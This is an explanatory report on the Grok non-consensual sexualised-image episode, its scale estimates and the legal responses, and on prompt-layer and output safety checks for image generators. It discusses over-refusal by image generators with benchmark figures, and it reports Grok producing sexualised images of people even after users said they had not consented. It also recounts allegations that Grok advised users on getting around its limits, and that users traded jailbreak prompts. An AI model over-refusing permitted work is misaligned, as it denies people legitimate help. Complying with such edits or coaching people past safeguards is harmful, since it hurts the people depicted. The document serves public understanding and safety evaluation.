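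Telling Grok that the subjects did not consent didn't reliably stop it from producing sexualised images of them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced such images after users had explicitly said this. This is a worse failure than missing an ambiguous request, because the prompt stated that consent was absent, which is information a check normally lacks.

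Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, alleging that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and that it gives users advice on getting around its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company says it has tightened its protections.

### How many images?

Three groups and one researcher estimated the scale of sexualised Grok images on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted what Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January.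 AI Forensics looked at the clothing in the images.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 sampled from 4.6 million, 29 December–8 January | men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3.0 million; about 23,000 appeared to show children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
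| Genevieve Oh | posts over 24 hours | sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | about 6,700 an hour, against 79 for the other top five sites |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December–1 January, and a later check | people in minimal attire | about half, then under 10% |

The totals are closer than they look. Averaged over the period, CCDH's estimate is about 11,400 images an hour and that of Conger and colleagues is about 8,300, compared with Oh's 6,700. Different definitions could easily account for the differences, since CCDH counted men and children as well as women. Conger and colleagues also describe their figure as conservative.

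Sampling error hardly matters for CCDH's main figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw counts, 12,995 sexualised images in the sample of 20,000, of which 101 probably showed children. With p as the sexualised share, the 95% margin on it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is much looser because it rests on only 101 images. Chance alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes in judging age.

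The figure for children is also easy to misread. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's estimate isn't a minimum, and its definition of "sexualised" includes swimwear, so some of those images may not meet the legal definition of such material. Others clearly alarmed the people who found them, and Gilmour reports that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January.

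The larger problem is that the four counts may include sexualised images that are not abusive. None of them establishes whether the person consented, what the user typed, or whether the original photo was already sexualised. If a swimwear model asked Grok to replace the background of her own beach photo, CCDH's definition could count the result as sexualised. Nobody knows how common such cases were, but even if only one in ten of CCDH's three million images was an unwanted edit, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

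The counts, which are estimates of what Grok posted on X, also leave out everything that users made privately in the app or on the website, where the rules were looser. Grok's total output was therefore higher.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison shows how much a built-in editing tool on a big social network can increase the volume of sexualised images. It doesn't show that Grok did more harm, because a pornographic video and a bikini picture are hardly equivalent.

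### What xAI's rules allowed

Grok's filters were probably not designed to block most of these images. Grok usually refused to produce nudity but complied when users asked it to edit photographs to put people in revealing clothes, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. It did not clearly prohibit putting an adult stranger in a bikini, and the software did not block such edits until January.

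xAI's instructions to Grok also favoured compliance. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's published system prompt, the standing text that guides its answers, instructed it to "assume good intent". The prompt also allegedly stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage, and imposed few limits on sexual content. xAI also marketed a "spicy mode", which Virginia alleges it built to produce nudity.

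Assuming good intent is a reasonable way to avoid over-refusal when an adult asks for a sexy picture of an invented character. It is a poor assumption when the input is a photo of someone else, because the sender's intentions can't substitute for the subject's consent. A system that treats both requests alike will edit photos for many people who don't have the subject's permission.

xAI's policy prohibited sexualised images of children from the start, so those images were failures of enforcement. The leotards that Grok drew after 14 January seem to reflect a narrow reading of "revealing clothing". The nudity on the app and website reflects xAI's choice not to apply the new restriction there.

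Which remedy would have worked depends on whether the unwanted edits broke the existing rules. If, as a made-up example, the rules allowed nine in ten of them, a perfect filter for rule-breaking would have stopped only one in ten. Stopping the rest required a new rule, but X's January rule also blocks people who want to try on a swimsuit in a photo of themselves. The checks on Grok measured what still got through, not how many legitimate edits the rule stopped.

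xAI and Musk mostly blame users. Musk's first reaction was amusement. When Grok put Musk's head on a picture of a man in a bikini, Musk answered "perfect", as Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, recounts. After reports that users were doing this to children, Musk warned that they would "suffer consequences". In mid-January Musk posted that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it creates images only when users ask, and that it refuses anything illegal.

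xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its fullest account came in November 2026, in reply to the state lawsuits. As Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports, the company said that people who tried to make sexual material involving minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that it had acted promptly, and that its protections are designed to refuse explicit images of minors or real people. In July it had sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse imagery with Grok.

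This account is plausible for some cases, since users did trade "jailbreak" prompts, wordings designed to get past Grok's limits, although Virginia alleges that the company was slow to respond to them. But a prompt like "put her in a bikini" doesn't circumvent any limit. The company's statement is also about "explicit" images, and a model could refuse all of those and still have produced most of what CCDH counted.

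xAI appears to have done little to prepare. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. xAI does send reports of suspected abuse imagery to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but Dupré notes that, according to the center, more than 90% of them lacked information it needed to act.

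### Harm to the people in the pictures

The victims on X ranged from performers on the subscription site OnlyFans to a deputy prime minister, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Conger and colleagues found actresses and influencers among the victims, but also everyday users. On 5 January, one woman wrote under an altered picture of herself that she had not given permission and wanted it deleted immediately.

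Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing xAI. Dupré reports that abusers turned ordinary yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them into sexual material and spread it online. The complaint, quoted in Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*, describes a lasting injury, in which a child stays recognisable in a video that looks real to anyone who sees it. These are allegations, but the injury they describe is plausible, because even classmates who know the video is fake will have seen it.

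Surveys suggest the problem was already common among young people before Grok's editing feature was released. In 2025 the child-safety organisation Thorn published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About one in eight knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake nude, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. Most respondents (84%) thought such images harm the person shown. The survey is good evidence of how widespread the practice is, but weaker evidence of how long the damage lasts, because Thorn didn't follow victims over time.

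Women in public life are targets far more often than men. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argues that such images have a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation. This effect is harder to demonstrate than the skew towards women, because there is little record of women who decide not to run for office or who stop posting. Some victims become more outspoken. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a past target of deepfakes, now campaigns for enforcement.

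Much of this evidence concerns nudes and pornography. A bikini edit may not do as much damage, but it could still do some. Grok's images appeared in public in large numbers, and some showed women in degrading or violent scenes.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornographic material. The case therefore concerns X, although the checks in January had found the most explicit images on Grok's own app and website.

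Ofcom then tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. On 14 October, after X had changed its age checks, Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open then, with no provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data protection regulator is running a separate inquiry.

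The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. The investigation had reached no outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that X had failed in its duty to assess risks. None of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in late 2025 had nothing to do with these images, although it is sometimes mentioned alongside Grok. It was mainly for misleading blue checkmarks, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

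The main US federal law on such images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act would have covered only part of the Grok episode. The removal duty began four months too late, the Act criminalises publishing an image but not making one, and "intimate" means nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes an ordinary bikini edit.

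States and cities have used other laws. In January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to remove existing images, act against the users who made them, and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that California opened an investigation and that Baltimore sued in March.

The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits of 23 November rely on consumer protection law. The states accuse Musk's companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, so they don't have to prove that each image was illegal. Virginia wants $2,500 for every wilful violation, and both states want the companies to give up any illegal profits. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

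### Bans on "nudification" tools

A nudification tool is an app or website that turns photos of clothed people into nudes. Euronews (2026) reported that until 2026, EU law treated such images indirectly, as breaches of privacy or transparency rules. The Digital Services Act could apply to Grok because Grok was built into X, but it would not necessarily apply to a standalone app.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act closed much of this gap on 2 December 2026. The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or the person in "sexually explicit activities", without their explicit consent to that particular generation. Having posted a holiday photo or once posed nude does not count as consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

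A company breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. The provider of a general-purpose generator can also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Organisations that use someone else's system are liable only if they use it to make such material. Edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts, such as brightening an existing nude, don't count as manipulation.

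This design seems sensible because it penalises a provider for weak safeguards, not for every image that gets past them. But the ban's threshold is well above the edits that made Grok notorious, since on a plain reading, a picture of a stranger in a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. The ban would apply much more clearly to the nudity that AI Forensics found on Grok's app and website than to most of the images on X.

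On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Those ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Enforcement has barely begun, so it is too early to judge the law, but the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

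The fines may also deter small operators less than one would expect from the headlines. The maximum is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, so a site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. It is also unclear whether users of banned hosted services will move to models they can run at home.

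Britain has gone further in criminalising the creation of images. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, and the definition can include images of someone wearing only underwear. The government also announced that it would ban nudification tools through its Crime and Policing Bill. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

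In the United States, Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudification apps and Grok's role but thinks xAI is probably right about the law, which he considers far too broad. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who supported the EU's ban, had also warned that lawmakers needed to word it so that it would not catch legitimate uses.

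## Refusing a request before anything is generated

A rule like the one X announced in January 2026 works only if software can recognise the requests it covers. If the software does this before generation, the provider has spent little computing power and no harmful image exists yet. A prompt-layer check is a model or classifier that judges the request at this stage. If it finds a violation, the system usually refuses the request and the user gets no output.

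### From the user's message to the generator

In its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI described two stages at which a request to GPT-4o's image generator could be blocked before anything was generated. The user's message and any uploaded photo went first to the main chat model, whose safety training led it to refuse some requests. If the chat model accepted, it called the image generator as a tool. Separate text and image classifiers then checked the prompt, and if they flagged it, the tool produced nothing.

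When judging a request, a chat model can use the rest of the conversation, such as an earlier remark that the picture is for a school play. A classifier typically returns only a score, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photos of children, so a classifier sorted each uploaded photo into realistic child, realistic adult or neither. OpenAI deliberately set a cautious threshold, so that the classifier labelled doubtful cases "child". On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it caught 97% of the realistic children, but one in five of the images it labelled as realistic children showed something else. These errors presumably stopped some young-looking adults from editing their own pictures, which seems acceptable given what the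 check was there to prevent.

OpenAI's April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes special-purpose text classifiers as the first barrier. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* instead describes policy checks run by a language model, plus a combined analysis of the prompt and any uploaded image to spot malicious edits. The combined analysis matters for prompts like "remove her clothes", because the photo shows whether "her" refers to a statue or a real person. Developers who build on OpenAI's image models can choose between the default moderation level and a less restrictive one called "low", according to OpenAI's programming reference. For Sora 2, OpenAI describes text and image classifiers that can block a prompt before the video generator starts.

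### Why the words of a prompt mislead

Harmless requests can sound alarming. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of such prompts to measure over-refusal. One was for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused it, while Google's Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

The test set also includes harmful counterparts to some of the harmless prompts. In one pair, the harmless prompt describes a video game in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes, and the harmful one describes people in a warehouse charting such routes on a map. Cheng and colleagues report a refusal for the game prompt and an image for the warehouse prompt. Across prompts about illegal activities, two models also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 on ChatGPT's website refused 74% of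 the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%.

A list of forbidden words can't explain the smuggling example, because both prompts mention heroin smuggling. Perhaps "design" and "plans" made the game prompt look like a request for help with a crime. The "harmful" label is also debatable, since a picture of a warehouse full of smugglers could be a still from a television drama, and it's hard to see whom it would hurt.

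Harmful requests can also sound innocent. GPT-Image-2, the strictest generator that Zhu and colleagues tested, refused only 5.38% of their requests for images such as forged records and fake login screens. A prompt for a bank receipt can list a logo, a date and an amount without revealing whether the payment took place. Bullying can be even harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledges that users may harass someone in ways that only the target would recognise. If a boy once wet himself on a school trip, a picture of him beside a puddle could be cruel, but no check could detect that.

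A user can also supply false context. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive fiction, reports that GPT-Image-2 refused to make a game map titled "escape from the mental hospital". Across the models tested, some refusals were overcome by trying again, and others required a statement that the content was fictitious. Adding that statement is a minor inconvenience for a game designer, but someone with worse intentions can type it too. Accepting the statement therefore makes a check easier to fool, while ignoring it means that games will still be refused.

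Prompt classifiers often use compact language encoders because they have to answer quickly, and *InGuard* attributes some of their errors to these encoders' limited capacity. The Alibaba team's system instead reads the embeddings that the generator's own, much larger text encoder has already computed. It also sorts prompts into three grades instead of two, blocking unsafe prompts, leaving benign ones alone and adjusting the risky ones in between. With a further check during generation, it disturbed harmless requests 57.5–73.5% less than a conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers did, and was at least as safe. The test included near misses, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the cartoon character Doraemon but isn't him.

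*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small prompt-only detectors on collections of prompts about nudity and violence, with each detector set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector caught 25% of the unsafe prompts on average, and the other two caught 40–43%. The paper's own detector, which reads signals inside the generator after 15 of 50 denoising steps, caught 92–96%.

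These figures probably understate what a prompt check can do in ordinary use. Several of the collections consist of prompts written to get past safeguards. The prompts in another, I2P, often produce harmless pictures, so a detector that lets some through isn't necessarily wrong. The detectors are also much simpler than the language models OpenAI now uses.

A 5% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a public service. Suppose a share *p* of all requests is harmful, and a check catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. The share of its refusals that are justified is

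*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If one request in 100 is harmful (an invented figure), and a check refuses 42% of harmful requests (*r* = 0.42) and 5% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.05), then the harmful share of its refusals is 0.0042/(0.0042 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.08. More than nine in ten of the requests it refuses would be harmless.

### What chat-model refusals added in March 2025

OpenAI's addendum is unusual because it reports how often the system produced a policy-violating image and how often it refused a permitted request, both with and without refusals by the chat model. OpenAI added these refusals to a system that already had prompt classifiers and a check on the finished image.

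It did this on three sets of prompts. The first contained thousands of conversations, some with jailbreaks, from outside testers hired to break the safeguards ("red teamers"). OpenAI generated the second automatically to cover each part of its policy. The third was meant to reflect real use. In the table, each arrow points from the result without chat-model refusals to the result with them.

| Test set | Unsafe results (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Points of over-refusal added per point of unsafe results removed |
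|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 4.5 → 2.9 | 5.9 → 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1 → 2.5 | 10.1 → 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1 → 6.8 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last column is the ratio of the two changes. It is rough, especially for the realistic prompts, where rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.

On the human red-teaming data, adding the chat model's refusals doesn't seem worthwhile unless the images they stopped were much worse than the ones they wrongly prevented. On realistic prompts, the refusals seem to have almost no downside. The safeguard was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompts.

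Red teamers work close to the line between permitted and forbidden, so even their permitted requests tend to look suspicious. Most people's don't. If a share *b* of the permitted requests is borderline, the over-refusal rate is

*b* × (refusal rate on borderline requests) + (1 − *b*) × (refusal rate on plain requests).

A system that refuses 16% of borderline requests and 0.2% of plain ones would have an over-refusal rate of 14.4% on a test set where 90% of the permitted requests are borderline, and 0.7% on one where 3% are. The same system could therefore produce both of OpenAI's figures. These inputs are invented to fit those figures, so the example shows only that the explanation is arithmetically possible.

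Chat models show a similar pattern. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching a blank image to harmless requests sharply raised refusals of borderline ones but not of neutral ones. A test with only neutral requests would have missed the effect.

The safety benefit also depends on the test set. Chat-model refusals removed about 36% of the remaining unsafe results on the human red-teaming data, but only about 4% on the realistic prompts. The tradeoff looks small in realistic use mainly because the chat model had little effect there, good or bad. OpenAI doesn't explain why the realistic prompts led to more unsafe results than the adversarial ones. The 7.1% figure is not the share of all ChatGPT images that are unsafe, because OpenAI drew these prompts from across its safety categories.

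The results by topic are similarly mixed. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, chat-model refusals raised over-refusal on the human red-teaming data from 8.3% to 20.5%, the biggest jump in the addendum, and cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8%. Over-refusal therefore rose 3.2 points for each point by which unsafe results fell, a better rate than for the whole set. For erotic content, unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%.

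A provider that wants to know how many users will be annoyed by refusals should test with realistic prompts. But a military historian or a crime novelist may send borderline requests all day, and the red-teaming figure is probably closer to the truth for them.

### OVERT: five systems in 2025

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to compare different companies' systems. They started with harmless but suspicious-sounding questions written to test chatbots, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, turn most of them into image prompts in nine categories, including privacy, violence and sexual content. The same model then removed prompts that were actually harmful, and people checked a sample of its labels. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, which left 4,600 harmless prompts. Gemini also rewrote some of these into the harmful counterparts,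 of which 1,785 passed the checks.

The researchers ran the harmful set and 1,800 of the harmless prompts on Imagen 3, FLUX1.1 Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and DALL·E 3. They tested DALL·E 3 through its API and, on a smaller sample, through ChatGPT's website. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or the image was harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts with a safe response (%) |
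|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.2 |
| DALL·E 3, website | 51.7 | 82.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, and call this a fundamental trade-off. That correlation seems to come from 20 data points, one for each of five systems in each of four broad categories. Across the five systems' averages in the table, the correlation is only 0.70.

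Overall, DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and gave more safe responses to harmful ones. The comparison with Imagen 3 is especially clear for sexual content, where the two were almost equally safe (100% for Imagen 3 and 99.5% for the API), yet Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts and the API refused 34%. The API didn't do better in every category. On violence, for example, it gave fewer safe responses than either of the other models.

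Cheng and colleagues credit the API's text filter, which uses a large language model. That is plausible, since a model that understands a sentence should be better at distinguishing a sex-education poster from pornography. Better judgement can reduce both unsafe outputs and over-refusals, whereas a stricter threshold reduces the first but increases the second. DALL·E 3 may be an example of that trade-off. The researchers suspect that its website version used the same filters as the other version, but under a stricter policy. If so, the stricter policy raised safety by 15 points and over-refusal by 33.

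There are some reasons to be careful with OVERT's figures:

- The test measures whole systems. FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large relied on checking the finished image, so their results say little about prompt-layer checks.
- It applies one standard to every company. If Google's policy forbade some of the "harmless" prompts, Imagen 3 was following its rules when it refused them, and these weren't over-refusals in the sense used here.
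- The prompts are ones that already tripped a cautious model. A 29% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that Imagen 3 turned away 29% of ordinary users.

The results are also old. OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 in May 2026.

### Refusals by 2026 models

There is less evidence on current systems, and most of it comes from research on other questions. The largest result is from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes in image generators. The researchers wrote 1,831 neutral prompts, such as one for a person sprinting on a track, and requested three images for each. GPT-Image-2 failed to return 0.3% of the images, compared with 21.2% for Google's Nano Banana 2.

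Dai and colleagues don't establish that all the missing images were refusals, and some may have been technical failures. Most of the missing images were for prompts about race, religion and profession, but that is weak evidence of a filter, because such prompts make up about two-thirds of the benchmark. Google does have a particular reason to be cautious about race. Cheng and colleagues mention that an earlier Gemini image generator reportedly refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups.

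If most of Nano Banana 2's missing images were refusals, its readiness to refuse did not make it much safer, at least against forgery and similar misuse. It refused only 2.99% of the harmful requests from Zhu and colleagues, compared with 5.38% for GPT-Image-2. So GPT-Image-2 returned more of the harmless images and refused more of the harmful requests, much as DALL·E 3's API had outdone two rivals in 2025. The two tests cover very different topics, though, and Google's filters may be much better at stopping harmful content that neither test included.

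Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists what its policies forbid and mentions work on reducing false positives, but gives no refusal rates. OpenAI's two 2026 system cards report results on adversarial prompts but not how often acceptable requests are refused, which the 2025 addendum did report.

According to the April card, OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts through ChatGPT Images 2.0, and 685 of the resulting images broke its policy. By itself, the prompt-layer check would have caught 77.2% of those, and 8.8% were cases that the check on images missed. In thinking mode, the prompt-layer check would have caught only 47.8% of violations. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into permitted ones, so it produced violating images 6.7% of the time instead of 22.0%. The prompts that still led to violations were probably less obvious,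 and so harder for a prompt check to catch.

### The argument for refusing less

Joanne Jang led work on model behaviour at OpenAI when the GPT-4o generator came out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post written that week, Jang announced a move from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm.

Jang mainly argues that the losses from refusing are easy to overlook, because people can see a harmful image but not the jokes, lessons and designs that a refusal prevented. Jang also thinks it is a mistake to require small everyday benefits to outweigh hypothetical worst cases. Someone could use better memes to hurt another person, but Jang doesn't consider that a sufficient reason to withhold them. Since users keep finding good uses that the developers never imagined, Jang argues that lab employees "should not be the arbiters"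 of what people may create.

ChatGPT had been refusing requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. Jang pointed out that these refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. Because swastikas appear in history lessons as well as in propaganda, OpenAI would try to identify harmful uses instead of banning the symbol entirely. It would also end its blanket ban on images of public figures and let them opt out instead. For minors, Jang kept the old approach of choosing the stricter option when in doubt.

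Jang expected people to read this as OpenAI lowering its standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested other motives, noting that xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images and that AI companies were under political pressure in the United States to moderate less and be less "woke". Both may well have influenced OpenAI. But a policy adopted under competitive pressure can still be right, and the refusals Jang described seem to have been mistakes.

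A more serious objection is that the two kinds of error harm different people. If a check wrongly refuses a meme, the user loses a joke and can complain or rephrase. If it wrongly allows a humiliating picture, the person shown in it is harmed, though they never agreed to OpenAI's experiment in creative freedom. Jang's point about undervalued benefits is strongest where nobody else is involved, such as fantasy violence or a historical scene, and weaker for edits to a stranger's photo, as Grok's users demonstrated nine months later.

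Rules against specific harms are also harder to enforce than a blanket ban. Software can enforce "no swastikas" by recognising a shape, but to enforce "no swastikas that praise Nazism" it must interpret the picture. Such narrower rules can be misapplied. OpenAI blocked requests for the style of a living artist but allowed studio styles, yet The Decoder reported that ChatGPT sometimes refused to imitate the animation studio Ghibli on copyright grounds.

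One reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" people. OpenAI's opt-out covered people the model could already depict, so it did little for private people, whose photos others could still upload.

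## Checking the finished image or video before it is shown

An output check is a model or classifier that evaluates the finished image, video or audio before the user sees it. It can catch content that the prompt never mentioned, such as the faces that will probably fill a picture of "a busy market in Naples". It can also catch harmful scenes that the user described in innocent words. But by then the provider has already paid for the generation and the user has already waited for it.

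Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes which safety filters Google applies to the prompt and which to the finished image. Imagen is a Google image generator that businesses can build into their own products. A business can turn off pictures of people, and Google enforces that setting by checking the output for faces. Google screens both the prompt and the image for sexual content, violence, hate and photorealistic celebrities. It lists other filters only for the prompt, including those for dangerous content, vulgar language and personal information such as home addresses.

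The output check is run on each image separately, so a customer who asks for four pictures may get two, and doesn't pay for the blocked ones. A check on the prompt can only accept or refuse the whole request.

The prompt-only filters could become a weakness as generators get better at putting text in images. A generator that can look things up could put someone's home address on a poster even though the user never typed it. Early versions of Imagen couldn't add text to pictures on request, which may be why Google checked for personal details only in the prompt. Google also has internal filters that it doesn't describe, which may cover these cases.

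OpenAI checks finished images for dangerous biological content. It also tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 on biology and cybersecurity by adapting chatbot tests so that the generator wrote its reasoning and final answer inside a picture. Neither version of the model reached the "high" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biology check on images as a precaution.

### What the pixels don't contain

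An output check, like a prompt check, can't establish whether the person in a picture agreed to it. A provider that wants to block altered photos of strangers in pyjamas therefore has to block some pictures of models advertising pyjamas as well.

Complaints on Google's developer forum suggest that this happens. In a post titled *Nano Banana Pro*, a user of that model writes that the image safety filter has begun to block whole categories of clothing, forcing small businesses back to slow and expensive photoshoots. In another thread, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, one user objects that even sleepwear is blocked, and a second reports a similar problem while building a virtual try-on tool. These posts show that the filter causes problems for some users, but not how often it makes mistakes, because people whose pictures come out fine rarely write to a forum.

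Checking for truth is a slightly different problem. The check can assume that a photorealistic picture of a senator taking an envelope of cash is invented, because a generator made it. But it can't determine whether the picture will appear in a satirical magazine or a fake news report, or whether a forged receipt is a film prop or part of an expenses fraud.

OpenAI trained the model that checks Images 2.5 to consider the intent behind the prompt as well as the content policy. This helps only if the user reveals that intent. Google Cloud warns customers that Imagen may lack the context to judge what suits their audience, and asks them to check the results themselves.

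### Frames, descriptions and speech

A video check has to cover more material than an image check. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) described a system that scanned each video's frames, a text description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. A single frame is enough to reveal nudity. A description can cover an event that no single frame makes clear, such as a person standing on a bridge in one frame and gone in the next. The transcript can reveal a hateful speech over footage of a quiet lake.

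A transcript records the words but not the voice. If a video uses a well-known politician's voice for a harmless sentence the politician never said, the transcript contains nothing suspicious. The frames may show who is supposed to be speaking, but not if the voice plays over a landscape.

Two kinds of software checked Sora 2's finished videos. Classifiers looked for child sexual abuse imagery, and a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on its content policies looked for other violations. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18, for videos based on an upload that seemed to show a minor, and for Sora's public feed. A creator could therefore receive a video that OpenAI would keep out of the feed. This seems a good compromise for mildly shocking material, but it does less to protect the victim of a humiliating video, which the creator can download and send to the victim's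 friends.

OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive videos depend so heavily on context that classifiers can't easily detect them. For those, it relied partly on watermarks, metadata and a rule that real people could appear only with their consent.

### Two checks on 685 violating images

When OpenAI ran the 3,112 adversarial prompts through ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, 685 of the images made in standard mode broke the policy, according to the consensus of a grading model that judged each image ten times. OpenAI recorded which of these the output check and the prompt-layer check would each have caught, so the two checks can be compared.

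The output check caught 598 of these (87.3%), the prompt-layer check caught 529 (77.2%), and 658 (96.1%) triggered at least one of them. That left 27 that neither caught. The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

| | Output check caught it | Output check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-layer check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt-layer check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
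| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

With only the prompt-layer check, 156 violating images would have reached users, compared with 87 with only the output check. The output check was more useful on this test, but adding the prompt-layer check still cut its misses by more than two-thirds.

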